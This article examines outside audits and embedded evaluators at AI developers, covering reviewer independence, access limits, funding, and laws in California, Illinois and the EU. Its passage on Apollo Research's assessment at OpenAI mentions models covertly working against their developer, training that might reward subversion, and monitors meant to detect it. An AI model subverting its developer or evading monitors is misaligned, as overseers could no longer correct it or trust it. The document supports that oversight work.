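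For chemical and biological weapons, the reviewer is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and is now working on the August chapter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas METR doesn't. SecureBio also has one of the hardest verdicts to check, because novel weapons were the threat Anthropic was least certain about in February. The approval requirement is partly reasonable, since a careless review could show an attacker which steps a model makes easier. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

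### Auditing whether a company kept its promises

Compliance audits are the most familiar of these checks, but the public has seen the least of them. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic for committing to outside audits and has urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits of their own. The institute found that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

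Auditing a promise is much easier than estimating a risk, because the auditor can check records. Suppose a company has promised that a second person will approve every change to its filters. If an auditor draws 300 changes at random and finds an approval for each, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 1% of all changes were unapproved. The same calculation was of limited use for testing Heron's safeguards, because attackers look for the gaps. It works for old records, which are already fixed, but only if the auditor, rather than the company, chooses the sample.

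The auditor also needs a promise precise enough to break, which many of the frameworks don't offer.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, in consultation with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also can't have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Reviewers must have reasons to be candid too. Anthropic's example of a team this would exclude is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that got 80% of its income from them would seem to pass.

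Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but gives them fairly generous terms. They see everything except what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publicly criticise the report and the company's conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

But a full outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions stop readers from judging the conclusion. Version 3.0 defines a model as "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic decides whether a model does. So whether Anthropic must get an outside review depends on much the same judgement that METR found poorly supported. Anthropic concluded in August that AI hadn't doubled the pace of research, which made the review optional under that definition. The trust could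 still have requested one, but thezvi noted that it hadn't done so when the report came out. METR and SecureBio reviewed parts of the report under voluntary arrangements.

A reviewer's fear of losing work can make an endorsement almost uninformative. In an invented example, half of all risk reports are sound. A candid reviewer endorses 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones, so an endorsement raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to 82%. A reviewer who worries about the next contract endorses 90% of the sound reports and 70% of the unsound ones, so an endorsement raises that chance only to 56%. METR's endorsements are more informative because it has also published criticism.

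The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies about outside evaluators' financial and governance ties, but four of the nine companies didn't return it. The reviewers were worried about OpenAI and Google DeepMind paying evaluators, but those two companies had at least disclosed some information.

Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to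 be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it could still lose the partnership.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can in principle do all three kinds of check.

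Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. The terms followed a disagreement over how much control companies should have over what reviewers publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control.

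OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with the two reviews at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
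| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Needs OpenAI's agreement on which staff it speaks to; redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; can't publish on internal-only ones |
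| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's project is the closest to a test of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo proposed this design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which argued that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. Apollo could refute any of the four with one clear counterexample, but if it finds none, the support for that claim will be limited by how thoroughly it looked.

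Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that Transluce's staff started in early December. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and approves each person who takes part. They can read models' raw reasoning, many records of past training and test runs, and safety case documents. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but the public will get nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

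Apollo also faces limits on its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

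Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Boise State Public Radio reported both positions in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

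Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, their colleagues may now see answering evaluators' questions as a risk to their jobs.

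The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the programme as too limited to count as independent. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is more positive about the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

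The criticism of the access OpenAI gave assessors seems right, given what Altman promised. But the assessors secured the right to describe the limits of their work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right an essential part of its agreement. Readers who know that OpenAI refused a request can at least give the result less weight, which was harder when a company's lawyers approved the whole text.

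### What governments require

Most of this outside checking is still voluntary. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord may have made it awkward for a company to have no outside evaluator, but a signatory can still choose a friendly one and limit what it sees.

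Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028. Companies and auditors therefore have more than a year to prepare, and several generations of models will appear before the first mandatory audit.

California has considered how to decide who is fit to audit AI developers. The 2025 version of the bill SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and developers, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so the reliability of certification would have depended heavily on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

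The European Commission has had the strongest powers since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike in the voluntary schemes, the company doesn't choose the examiner, but the Commission still has to find examiners with the necessary expertise.

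*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November study of California's SB 53, accepts that companies hold much of the expertise and should design their own risk management. Government bodies would then verify what the companies claim. The study recommends that California strengthen the supply of evaluators, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the state, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This approach suits a field where nobody knows the best rules yet. However, if verification develops more slowly than the models, outsiders will mostly have to trust the companies in the meantime.

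### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations keep them independent of the companies but may not last. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years. Fees from the companies could pay for far more work but would create the conflict of interest that the open letter warned about. If a regulator collected a levy from all developers and used it to pay auditors, companies could fund audits without choosing who does them.

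Companies also have real secrets to protect. The details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to competitors and essential to judging the model's risk. Anthropic's approach is to let evaluators see the sensitive material and publish their conclusions. But secrets can then leak from the evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Strict security rules for evaluators are therefore reasonable, but security is a much weaker reason for a company to decide which of its employees evaluators may talk to.

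The shortage of people may be the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would have taken them about 49 eight-hour days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. AI tools will probably improve, but an evaluator who uses a company's model to investigate that company depends on it in another way.

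People who understand these systems move between the companies, the evaluators and government. Of the contributors to Carnegie's study, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives the companies' reports, and another is at Transluce. Such ties don't necessarily make them biased, and a strict rule against past ties would exclude many of the best-qualified auditors. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are more practical in so small a field.

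### What an audit can't repair

Audits are best at finding gaps between what a company says it does and what it does. An auditor who knew no biology could have compared Anthropic's list of systems with its list of filters and found that the weapons filters didn't cover contractors' traffic. Such an auditor could also have found the gaps that existed in OpenAI's monitoring before July.

An outsider can also improve a weak argument, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer. A second judgement is useful in itself, as long as the second group has its own tests.

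Even with full access, outsiders can't check a company's risk estimate against measurements that don't exist. If Heron's company gave an auditor all its records, the auditor could confirm the test score, the filters' coverage and the security level, but not that the threshold keeps the risk within the company's tolerance. METR's staff at Anthropic have the same difficulty with novel weapons and hidden misalignment. They can report that the company's evidence is thin, but they can't estimate the probability accurately themselves.

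This limits what a law can sensibly require auditors to certify. An auditor could honestly state that a company followed its framework, or that its report omitted nothing important. If the law required auditors to certify that the risk was acceptable, careful auditors would refuse, and companies would have to hire less careful ones.
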